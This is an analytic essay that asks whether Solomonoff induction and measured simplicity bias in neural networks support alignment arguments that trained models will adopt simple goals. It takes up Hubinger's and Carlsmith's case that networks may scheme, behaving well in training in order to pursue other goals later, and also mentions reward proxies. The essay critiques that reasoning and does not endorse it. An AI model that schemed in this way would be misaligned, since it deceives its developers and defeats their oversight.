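# Whether Solomonoff Induction Justifies Simplicity Arguments about Trained Neural Networks

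## The argument from Solomonoff induction to trained networks, and the concepts it uses

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, some researchers argue that a trained neural network will probably have the simplest goal or algorithm that fits its training. They reason that many goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and that simpler hypotheses are more probable than complicated ones. The second premise gets much of its authority from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later. A Solomonoff predictor treats every computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

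Writers draw different conclusions from the argument depending on which behaviour they take to be simple. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger infers that if training amounts to "finding the simplest model that fits the data", networks would probably scheme, meaning that they would behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes a less elaborate failure, in which a model adopts a simple proxy that correlates with reward because optimisation favours the proxy over the intended goal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that a language model biased towards a low-complexity fit to human feedback might smooth over the humans' mistakes.

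### Programs and the universal prior

Here, a program is a finite string of bits that makes a computer print something. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, since no program much shorter than the record will print it. The invariance theorem shows that changing the universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

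The universal prior describes the output of a universal machine whose input is a sequence of fair coin flips. The chance that the flips begin with a particular program of length L is 2^-L, which is one in 8 for a three-bit program and one in 1,024 for a ten-bit program. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes M(x) as the sum of 2^-L over all programs whose output begins with x.

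After seeing x, the predictor gives the next bit a probability of being 1 equal to M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose that only two programs reproduce the data so far, a ten-bit program that continues with 0 and a thirteen-bit program that continues with 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. The longer program is not discarded, and it would determine later predictions if the next bit turned out to be 1. No algorithm can compute M(x) exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually print something and which will run forever without printing anything.

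### Weights, training and inductive bias

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. Starting from w = 1, gradient descent raises w until it is close to 3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each change from a random batch of the examples.

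Examples alone never settle what the network should do on new inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Three observations show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) agree with these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given value. Asked where 0 goes, most people guess the identity function, f(x) = x, and answer 0. But the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits all three points and sends 0 to 9. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these functions over the others.

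Neural networks have inductive biases too. Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, the network could classify the objects by colour or by shape, both of which worked perfectly in training. According to Hubinger, it consistently classifies them by colour.

One possible source of such preferences is the parameter-function map, which maps a network's weights to the input-output function they compute. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have more settings than others. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two weights. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. In a quarter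 of the draws, both weights are positive and the network computes OR (output 1 if either input is 1). In another quarter, both are negative and the output is always 0. The remaining half divides equally among four functions: "copy the first input", "first and not second", and the same two with the inputs exchanged.

These shares are the network's function prior, P(f), the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. It is 1/4 for OR and 1/8 for "copy the first input". For AND it is zero, because no choice of two weights computes AND in this network. So the map gives some functions larger shares than others, but these need not be the simpler ones. Here OR gets twice the share of "copy the first input", even though most people would call copying the simpler rule.

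### The four steps

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, gives the clearest statement of why trained networks might favour similar functions to Solomonoff induction. It is an edited exchange about slides that Bushnaq had prepared for a talk. Consider all programs exactly 20 bits long. If a function needs only 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2^15 of the 2^20 programs compute it, a share of 2^-5. A function that needs 12 bits leaves 8 free and gets a share of 2^-12. Simpler functions therefore get larger shares without any added preference for short programs, because they leave more bits unused. *From SLT to AIT* (2025) calls these unused bits "garbage bits".

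Bushnaq suggests that weights behave like programs in this respect. A simple function constrains few of them, leaves the rest free to vary, and so fills exponentially more of the space of possible weights. Training by gradient descent would then be an approximation to Solomonoff induction that takes little compute. Bushnaq attached emphatic disclaimers to the slides and called the story oversimplified. A later post, *Proof idea* (2025), splits the story into two claims. The first is that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which starts from a prior over weights and reweights them by fit to the data, is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory. The second is that SGD roughly approximates such Bayesian learning.

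An argument about what goals a network will have requires both claims and usually relies on two more. The full argument has four steps.

1. The universal prior is the right prior for prediction.
2. A network with random weights has roughly that prior over functions, so that P(f) shrinks roughly as 2^-K(f).
3. Gradient descent keeps that prior while fitting the data: among the functions that fit, it finds each about as often as random weights would.
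4. Our estimates of how long a goal takes to describe track complexity in the sense that the earlier steps use.

Step 1 is a thesis about rational prediction that philosophers and computer scientists dispute. Ebtekar and colleagues make the strongest recent case for it. They prove that another predictor can beat a suitably informed Solomonoff predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. Sterkenburg (2026) took a more sceptical view a few months earlier, arguing in *Solomonoff Induction* that any learner we can run must rest on restrictive assumptions, and that a computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

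Step 2 is less definite than it sounds. As Sterkenburg points out, for any computable prediction method one can choose a universal machine, and limits on its resources, that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Step 2 therefore has content only if its proponents fix the machine, or some other measure of complexity, before they look at the network. Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2023), who measured the bias, claim less than step 2 requires. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they observe that networks are computable and so cannot reproduce the universal prior, and they describe a "qualitative similarity". A proof can also connect networks to K without establishing step 2. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that in networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, the smallest total size of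 weights that can compute a function tracks the function's Kolmogorov complexity, but also reports that random weights in such networks do not easily yield the universal prior.

The tiny network shows how step 3 can fail. Suppose training consists of one example: when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the output should be 1. Of the random weight settings that satisfy this, half compute OR, a quarter compute "copy the first input" and a quarter compute "first and not second". Now suppose gradient descent starts from random weights, with the error measured by how far the weighted sum falls below zero, and stops as soon as the output is right. Only the first weight changes, because the second input is 0. To compute "copy the first input", the first weight must outweigh a negative second weight, but if it starts negative, it stops just above zero and is too small to do so. OR still results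 from half the runs, but the share that compute "copy the first input" falls from a quarter to an eighth, and the share that compute "first and not second" rises to three eighths. Both procedures use the same map and the same example, so the difference comes from the path gradient descent takes through weight space.

We can't infer from such a small case how large the distortion is in real networks. In the exchange with Bushnaq, Vaintrob thinks it is large because what SGD can find by small steps matters more than which solution fills the most volume. Bushnaq agreed that SGD does not sample the prior correctly but defended the slides as a first approximation.

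Step 4 concerns the people making the argument. Hubinger defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down, then compares kinds of network by what each must encode. By this measure, a network that values exactly what its developers want must encode the whole training objective, while a schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. Hubinger reaches this ranking by reflection, without measuring any network. "Gold coins" is a short phrase in English because English speakers already share the concepts behind it, but its length doesn't determine how many bits the goal would take up in a particular network's weights.

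### A norm for reasoners and a prediction about training

Talk of "simplicity" conflates two questions: how an ideal reasoner should weigh hypotheses before seeing evidence, and what a physical process, gradient descent on a given network with given data, will output. Step 1 answers the first question, and steps 2 and 3 bear on the second. The prediction about goals does not depend on step 1, because if steps 2 to 4 hold, trained networks will tend to have goals that we judge simple, whether or not the universal prior is rational.

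The two questions are also easy to confuse because "simpler" can simply mean "more probable". Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), imagines a town of a thousand people who are all equally likely to have committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" might have a probability of one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish, whereas "a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several. The first hypothesis is simpler only in the sense that it was more probable to begin with. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and contrasts it with Occam's razor, the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simple by some independent standard are more likely to be true. In the trivial sense, OR is simpler than "copy the first input" in the tiny network because its probability is 1/4 (two bits) rather than 1/8 (three bits). Every prior favours simplicity in this sense. A claim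 that training favours simple goals therefore needs a measure of simplicity defined independently of the training outcomes.

Step 1 could be true and the other steps false. Suppose, for example, that a learner can represent only cubics beginning x³ − 4x². This family has 361 members, as many as the family of straight lines, so the learner is no less selective than one that fits lines. Given the three observations from the earlier example, it selects x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 and predicts 9, whereas an ideal reasoner with an ordinary universal machine would favour 0. The universal prior could still be the correct standard for prediction, and the learner would fall short of it. Real networks might fall short in less obvious ways, and human guesses about the length of goals might also be poor. Ebtekar and colleagues are confident in step 1, but they leave open whether the bias in a network's weight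 space extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

Conversely, someone who thinks Occam's razor has no rational basis could coherently accept steps 2 and 3, because experiments can test both. To test step 2, a laboratory can draw random weights many times, count how often each function appears, and compare the counts with a measure of complexity fixed beforehand. To test step 3, it can train the same network many times and compare how often each function appears with the frequencies from random weights. The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose holds that networks are biased towards functions that are "simple" in some sense, but strongly doubts that this sense has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) predicts an AI's motivations from what training rewards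 together with "implicit priors" over patterns of cognition. Those priors are supposed facts about training, and the model doesn't depend on any claim about what an ideal reasoner should believe.

One serious reason to think the two questions connect is that engineers keep the architectures that generalise well and drop the others. Hubinger argues that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, so this selection pushes networks towards a simplicity bias. Ebtekar and colleagues hold that broad generalisation requires a bias approaching the universal one. The norm would then shape networks indirectly, through the choices of people who want good predictions. This reasonably explains why networks predict held-out data well, but it gives weaker support to claims about their goals. By assumption, a schemer and an honest network would give the same outputs on everything the engineers test, so selecting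 for good test scores cannot favour one over the other. A bias that has worked well on thousands of tasks may still influence which of the two training produces, but only evidence about networks could show that it does.

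## What Solomonoff's guarantees establish and what they leave open

Step 1 is the claim that the universal prior is the right prior for prediction, and its main support is a theorem about how much Solomonoff's predictor can lose. The theorem measures performance by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives a loss of three bits, and 1 gives no loss. The probability a predictor assigns to a sequence x is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive bits, so its total loss on x is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to x.

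### The regret bound

Take any list of predictors and give each a positive weight, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of these predictors gives x a probability ξ(x), the weighted sum of the probabilities that the listed predictors give it. Let p be one predictor on the list and w its weight. The sum includes the term w·p(x), and no term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w·p(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

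−log ξ(x) ≤ −log p(x) + log(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and −log p(x) is the total loss of p. The mixture's regret, meaning its excess loss over p, is therefore at most log(1/w), where w is p's weight. This bound holds however long x is, even if an adversary chose it.

If p has a weight of 1/1,024, the regret is at most 10 bits. If p also predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less on at most ten occasions, because each one adds at least one bit to the regret.

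Solomonoff's mixture combines every predictor that a program can compute, and some that a program can only approximate from below, giving more weight to shorter programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states that, as a result, the mixture's excess loss over any other machine's predictions is less than the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine imitate that machine.

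The bound is relative, so if nothing on the list predicts the data well, the mixture may not either. It also limits the mixture's total extra loss, but not when that loss occurs. If the best predictor needs a program of 1,000 bits, the mixture may lose up to 1,000 bits more than that predictor, and all of that loss could come early. Assigning probability one half to every bit would lose exactly 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 bits of data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture beats guessing over that stretch.

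### Dominance without simplicity

The derivation used only dominance, the property that the mixture ξ(x) is never less than a fixed fraction of p(x). Dominance holds for any positive weights, including weights that favour programs with many 1s. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because of dominance, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation.

The universal prior can also come from biased coin flips. Suppose the flips that feed the machine come up 1 three quarters of the time. A twenty-bit program consisting entirely of 1s then has a probability of about 0.003, over three thousand times that of a ten-bit program consisting entirely of 0s, which is about one in a million. Yet Sterkenburg cites a theorem that biased coins of this kind, taken over all suitable universal machines, generate exactly the same class of priors as fair coins. The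 same prior can therefore look like a preference for short programs under one description and like something else under another.

Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Since the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than 1,000 predictors can have a weight above 1/1,000, and any weighting of an infinite list must give almost all the long programs very little weight. But this doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses gets more weight, and arguments about which goal a network will acquire compare particular hypotheses.

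### What a computable predictor keeps

The guarantee against every computable rival belongs to the full mixture, which no program can compute. No computable predictor can have this guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the bit it considers less likely. On this sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit at every step and the program loses none, so the predictor's regret grows without limit.

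Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, where k is the number of 1s among the n bits so far. If Putnam's construction breaks ties by choosing 0, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Most people would spot the pattern within a few bits, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above one half.

Adding "alternate" to the list of predictors gives a new mixture, but if that mixture is computable, it has its own contrary sequence. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the mixture's prediction for the next bit, but it can't determine how close the current estimate is. Anyone using the prediction has to stop at some estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction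 applies to it too.

Approximations of Solomonoff induction keep part of its guarantee. The regret derivation works for any list of predictors, so a mixture over all programs shorter than 50 bits, each cut off after a million steps, keeps its bound relative to those programs. It is no longer universal, because it has no guarantee relative to the predictors that its limits exclude.

A trained network is usually not an exact mixture over even a short list of environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the guarantee still holds when a learned predictor only approximates the mixture. They suppose that on sequences drawn from the mixture, the learned predictor's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. The extra squared prediction error is then at most about 0.69η when averaged over environments weighted by their prior,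 but it can be of the order of η times 2^K in a single environment of complexity K.

If η is 0.01, their proof of the bad case can use an opening string to which the mixture assigns probability 2^-20, about one in a million. The proof alters the predictor so that it treats the 10,485 bits after this opening as coin tosses. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the expected extra loss stays within 0.01. But in an environment that always begins with this opening, the predictor does no better than chance for 10,485 bits in a row. A predictor can therefore have an excellent average score and still predict very poorly in rare circumstances. This matters for arguments about scheming, which concern what a network does when it has an opportunity that was rare or absent in training.

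Li and Teng started from work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences generated by random programs. In that work the universal prior enters through the training data, whereas Step 2 is the claim that random weights already have roughly this prior before the network sees any data. Ebtekar and colleagues warn against conflating the two. Fitting sequences from a universal prior doesn't determine how a learner behaves on unseen inputs, so they think good performance on those inputs must come partly from the network's own inductive bias.

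### The choice of machine

Suppose that two hypotheses, A and B, fit all the data equally well. On one universal machine, the shortest program for A is 100 bits long and the shortest for B is 110. On another machine, the lengths are 130 bits for A and 115 for B. The changes of 30 bits and 5 bits are both within an invariance constant of 30. If we count only the shortest programs, the odds are 2^10 to 1 (about a thousand to one) in favour of A on the first machine and 2^15 to 1 (about 33,000 to one) in favour of B on the second.

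More data of the same kind will not help to separate two hypotheses that predict it equally well. Bayesian updating multiplies their odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the data, and here that ratio is always 1. The odds therefore stay at their initial value, which depends entirely on the choice of universal machine. The same is true of an honest network and a schemer that behaves identically in training.

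If the invariance constant is 30 bits, switching machines could raise one description length by 30 bits and lower another by 30, so their ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if they differ by more than 60 bits. An argument that one goal is simpler than another therefore needs a gap of more than twice the constant, or a reason to prefer one machine. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one machine written for the other, and for practical programming languages it can be many thousands of bits.

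Specialists in algorithmic information theory know this and usually work around it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that the field treats the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant because it proves only theorems that hold for every choice. This is reasonable for long sequences. A thirty-bit difference spread over a million-bit sequence is negligible per symbol, and Sterkenburg notes that for two fixed machines the complexity per symbol converges as a sequence grows. But a goal does not keep growing like a sequence, so this convergence does not help when comparing goals. The ranking of A and B depends on the choice of machine, so by the field's own standard it is not a result of the theory.

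The same freedom lets any computable predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, as Sterkenburg points out, so step 2 needs a machine fixed in advance. For any such predictor P, however bad, we can define a machine that runs P if its program begins with 1, and acts as an ordinary universal machine if its program begins with a thousand 0s and then a 1. This machine is universal because it can run any ordinary program placed after the long prefix. But if we allow only programs of up to 1,000 bits, it can run only P, so the approximate mixture is P. Raising the limit brings the approximation closer to the machine's full universal prior, as it would for any other universal machine.

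The machine is contrived, and Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a more natural one. But those arguments would have to come from outside the theory, because the regret bound holds for contrived and natural machines alike. For the same reason, Sterkenburg doubts that the bias Mingard and colleagues measured in random networks is evidence about "the" universal prior.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction often answer the problem of machine choice by appealing to convergence. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so if a computable random process generates the data, their predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities and hence to each other. Defenders answer the problem of uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders can't give both answers, and Sterkenburg endorses the point. Two computable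 approximations need not dominate each other, so their predictions need not converge. On the alternating sequence 0101…, for example, Laplace's rule stays near one half, while a mixture that includes the hypothesis that the bits alternate soon becomes almost certain of each bit.

Even approximations chosen because they converge with one another each fail on some computable sequences. Guaranteeing their agreement therefore requires shared assumptions about which sequences to neglect, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. A network is computable, so anyone applying the theory to networks is already using an approximation and can't dismiss the choice of machine by saying that its effect disappears with enough data.

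### Replies in defence of the ideal

Ray Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction, despite being uncomputable. Many norms of reasoning, such as consistency, are useful even though nobody meets them perfectly. This supports using the universal prior as an ideal to compare predictors with, but it doesn't show that any given predictor comes close to the ideal. Sterkenburg thinks the ideal also provides weak guidance, amounting to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

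Marcus Hutter, the theory's most prominent advocate, has long defended the gold-standard view. In a revised defence written with Ebtekar and Sutherland, he concedes much to the critics. They accept that "simplicity" can name any preference, and they replace it with accessibility from an "information vantage point". They give the universal machine a second input, an oracle, containing all the information the reasoner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can fetch it if the oracle includes the web. If the reasoner has a more suitable programming language, the oracle already contains its interpreter, and a program needs only the interpreter's address.

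The earlier example shows how much this can help. Suppose the oracle contains interpreters for both machines, each with a five-bit address. Starting from the first machine, A still takes 100 bits and B 110. Starting from the second, A now takes 105 bits, because a program can call the first machine's interpreter instead of spelling it out. B takes 115 bits whether or not its program does this. A therefore takes 10 fewer bits than B from both starting points.

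This reply saves a substantial version of step 1. A reasoner with unlimited computing power and a given stock of information has good reason to use the corresponding universal prior, since an accessible rival can beat it only by a small margin. However, complexity now depends on what is in the oracle. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the oracle might contain common computing primitives for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a pretrained one. The same goal could then require a long description in a fresh network and a short one in a network that has already learned the relevant concepts. To say which goals are simple for a network, we would need to know what its oracle contains, which the regret theorem does not determine.

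Young raises a separate problem with modelling language models as Solomonoff predictors. Solomonoff induction continues a single sequence, whereas engineers train networks on many separate texts. Joining the texts into one sequence can add information that they didn't contain, such as their order if someone has sorted them. Young therefore puts a prior over universal machines and lets the dataset shift weight towards the machines that predict it best. The average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. This preserves an ideal of learning from data, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a machine. Young also proves that the resulting priors are exactly the class of Solomonoff priors, so choosing a prior over machines leaves the same freedom as choosing a machine.

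A more empirical defence does not depend on an ideal reasoner. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world problems share much structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it. Most possible strings are incompressible, but the data people care about rarely are, and a preference for low complexity is enough for learning on low-complexity data. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this can't justify the preference from scratch, since inferring from past problems to future ones is itself induction. That limitation is acceptable if the aim is to explain why networks work rather than to refute a sceptic about induction.

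Goldblum and colleagues' claim is also fairly safe from the choice of machine. If a million-bit dataset compresses to 100,000 bits on one machine, it would still be highly compressible on another, even if the constant between the machines were 10,000 bits. That constant would be a thousand times larger than the 10-bit gap between A and B, and would swamp it.

### Whether learning theory favours short hypotheses

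A different theorem seems to support Occam's razor without relying on a universal prior. It comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the theory of how many examples a learner needs to be confident of a low error rate. Suppose a learner considers 1,000 rules, fixed in advance, and finds one that fits 200 independent examples. A rule with a true error rate of 10% fits them all with probability 0.9^200. Even if all 1,000 rules were that bad, the chance that any would fit all 200 examples is below one in a million. In 1987 Blumer and colleagues applied this reasoning to "Occam algorithms", which look for a rule with a short description. There are few short strings, so a learner that finds a short rule has searched only a small set.

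Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, replied that a very similar theorem would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor". The proof depends on the number of rules the learner considers, not their length, so it works equally well for a small set of the most complex rules. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) had made the same point with a different example. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is m raised to the power m^m, where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but the same error bound applies because there are few of them.

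The computer scientist Ming Li, co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, responded in the mailing-list thread *Occam's razor justification, missing page number* (2024). Li argued that if a learner favours only a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low. This is true of Shalizi's example, because a short formula and a value of m specify each rule, but it isn't true of every small set. A thousand long rules drawn at random before the data arrive would also satisfy the theorem, and nearly all of them would have high Kolmogorov complexity. A learner who had the list would need only ten bits to pick out any one rule, but those ten bits measure the rule's complexity relative to the list.

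Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) offer a fuller defence in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. They object that there may be no "most complex" rules, since a rule can have infinitely many descriptions of ever greater length. Their more important point is that a small set is useless unless it contains the true rule or something close to it. An Occam learner can keep raising the length limit until its set includes the true rule, but a learner that starts from an arbitrary small set needs some prior knowledge to expect the true rule to be in it. Shalizi has since commented that he sympathises with much of this but considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined. They depend on the language used to write the rules, but so do the original Occam algorithms.

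The two sides agree on the main question. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They do defend searching by length on pragmatic grounds, because when we know little about the target, it is an orderly way to keep the set of hypotheses small and still reach the truth eventually. They add that another discrete measure with an obvious minimum could in principle replace length. Sterkenburg is slightly more generous and defends a qualified justification of Occam's razor in a 2024 paper on statistical learning theory. That justification concerns the simplicity of whole classes of hypotheses, not of the individual hypotheses in them.

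## Simplicity bias in networks with random weights

Step 2 is the claim that the probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes a function f shrinks roughly as 2^-K(f). Leonid Levin proved a result of this form for universal machines in 1974. Ordinary networks are not universal machines, so support for step 2 comes from a weaker bound and from experiments in which researchers draw random weights and count the resulting functions.

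### Levin's coding theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that a universal machine fed fair coin flips prints exactly x and then stops. This chance, P(x), differs slightly from M(x), the chance that the output merely begins with x. The machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, and K(x) is here the length of the shortest such program for x. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, state the theorem as

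2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c is a constant that does not depend on x.

The left half is easy to prove. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so the coin flips produce that program with probability 2^-K(x), and any other programs for x can only add to the probability of x. The right half is harder, because the proof must rule out the possibility that x is probable only because it has a huge number of long programs, with no short one. Suppose 2^30 different programs, each 40 bits long, all print x. Together they give x a probability of 2^30 × 2^-40, or 2^-10, so the theorem implies that x also has a program of at most 10 + c bits.

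On a universal machine, a string is common if and only if it is simple, up to the constant. Step 2 requires the same equivalence for networks, with weights in place of programs.

Dingle and colleagues list three obstacles to using the theorem outside the theory of computation. First, nobody can compute K in general. Second, the constant is unknown, and it is guaranteed to be negligible only when K is very large. Third, most of the maps (rules that turn inputs into outputs) that scientists and engineers study are not universal machines. All three obstacles apply to the parameter-function map, which turns settings of the weights into functions.

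### A one-sided bound for computable maps

Dingle and colleagues keep only the right half of the theorem. For any computable map with finitely many inputs, let P(x) be the share of inputs that produce the output x. Someone who has the map can run it on every input, list the outputs with their shares, and assign short codewords to common outputs and long ones to rare outputs. A standard code gives x a codeword of about 1 − log P(x) bits, which is 4 bits for an output with a share of 1/8 and 11 bits for one with a share of 1/1,024. The map and the codeword are enough to reconstruct x. A common output therefore has a short description given the map, and if the map takes few bits to describe, the output has a short description even without being given the map.

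To get predictions from this, they replace K with a computable stand-in, K̃, usually based on a compression algorithm, and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b).

The replacement is an assumption, which the paper calls an ansatz and supports with tests. The paper estimates a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest value of K̃. If a map had 2^128 outputs and the most complex scored 160, a would be 0.8, and ten extra bits of complexity would lower the upper bound on P(x) by a factor of 2^8, or 256. The paper sets b to zero by default or fits it to a small sample. The bound worked well for systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading, with slopes a between 0.13 and 0.60. The slope depends on the units of K̃, so a value below 1 does not by itself show that a map is less biased than a universal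 machine.

The requirement that the map be simple matters because a complex map can strongly favor some outputs without favoring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a 32-bit input by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and converts each entry of the result to 0 or 1 according to its sign, much as a layer of a simple neural network does. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Specifying the matrix takes 1,024 bits, far more than specifying any 32-bit output, so an output can be common because of the details of the matrix. When they built each matrix by repeatedly shifting a single row, simplicity bias appeared only if that row was very simple.

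An untrained network passes this test more easily because a short program can compute its map. The program reads a list of weights, places them in a standard architecture and evaluates the resulting network on every input.

The bound lacks the left half of Levin's theorem. On a universal machine, simple outputs cannot be very rare because the shortest program for x is one of the possible inputs. A less powerful map may have no input that corresponds to that program. For example, the tiny network from the first section can't compute AND, so AND has probability zero even though it is about as simple as OR. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes such outputs as simple in themselves but hard for the particular map to produce. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and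 outputs* (2019), they are a general feature of maps that are not universal.

Simple outputs with probabilities far below the upper bound make up little of the total probability, because there are few simple outputs. At most about 2^k outputs have complexity k, and the upper bound on the probability of each is 2^-k. If all of them were at least ten bits below that bound, each would have a probability of at most 2^-(k+10), and their total probability would be at most about 2^-10, or one in a thousand. A randomly chosen input therefore usually gives an output fairly near the bound, whereas an output picked from a list of all outputs may be far below it.

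In alignment arguments, someone usually thinks of a goal, judges that it has a short description and infers that it is probable. The bound supports the reverse inference, from probable to simple. It would hold even if a network could compute only a few very simple functions, so that every other simple function had a probability of zero.

### Counting the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the bound on a network small enough for direct counting. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits can form 128 inputs, so the network's function is a table of 128 output bits. There are 2^128 such tables, about 3 × 10^38, and the researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them.

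They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often the network produced each table. Some tables appeared very often, whereas if all tables were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat in ten billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. Drawing the weights from bell curves or uniform distributions with various spreads made very little difference.

When they ranked the tables by frequency, the curve closely matched Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. For this network the law is

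P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7r),

where r is the rank. It has no adjustable parameters, because the number of possible tables fixes the 88.7. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the least common one about 3 × 10^-41, which is the source of the estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude.

Most of that range is extrapolated, because a sample of ten billion can cover at most about ten orders of magnitude. If Zipf's law holds throughout, only the hundred million or so most common functions would be expected to appear in such a sample, and together they account for about 22% of the probability. The remaining 78% would belong to functions that are each too rare for the experiment to measure. Nobody has counted those functions, though the law's good fit to the most common functions is a reason to trust it for the rarer ones.

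Zipf's law doesn't determine which functions are common, since the curve would look the same if the most complicated tables were at the top. To find out whether the common tables were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a 1976 compression algorithm. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it can no longer copy from what it has already read. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length (7 for a 128-bit table).

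When the inputs are listed in numerical order, the table for the function "copy the first input" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The algorithm cuts this into three words (a single 0, then 63 zeros and a 1, then the remaining ones), so the complexity is 21. A special rule gives a table of all zeros a complexity of 7. The complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function, but the researchers argue that a simple ordering has a negligible effect.

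In a sample of 100 million random networks, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound predicts. The analysis excluded functions that appeared only once, because one appearance in 100 million draws gives an estimated probability of 10^-8 when the true probability may be far lower. Probability correlated similarly with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and with measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

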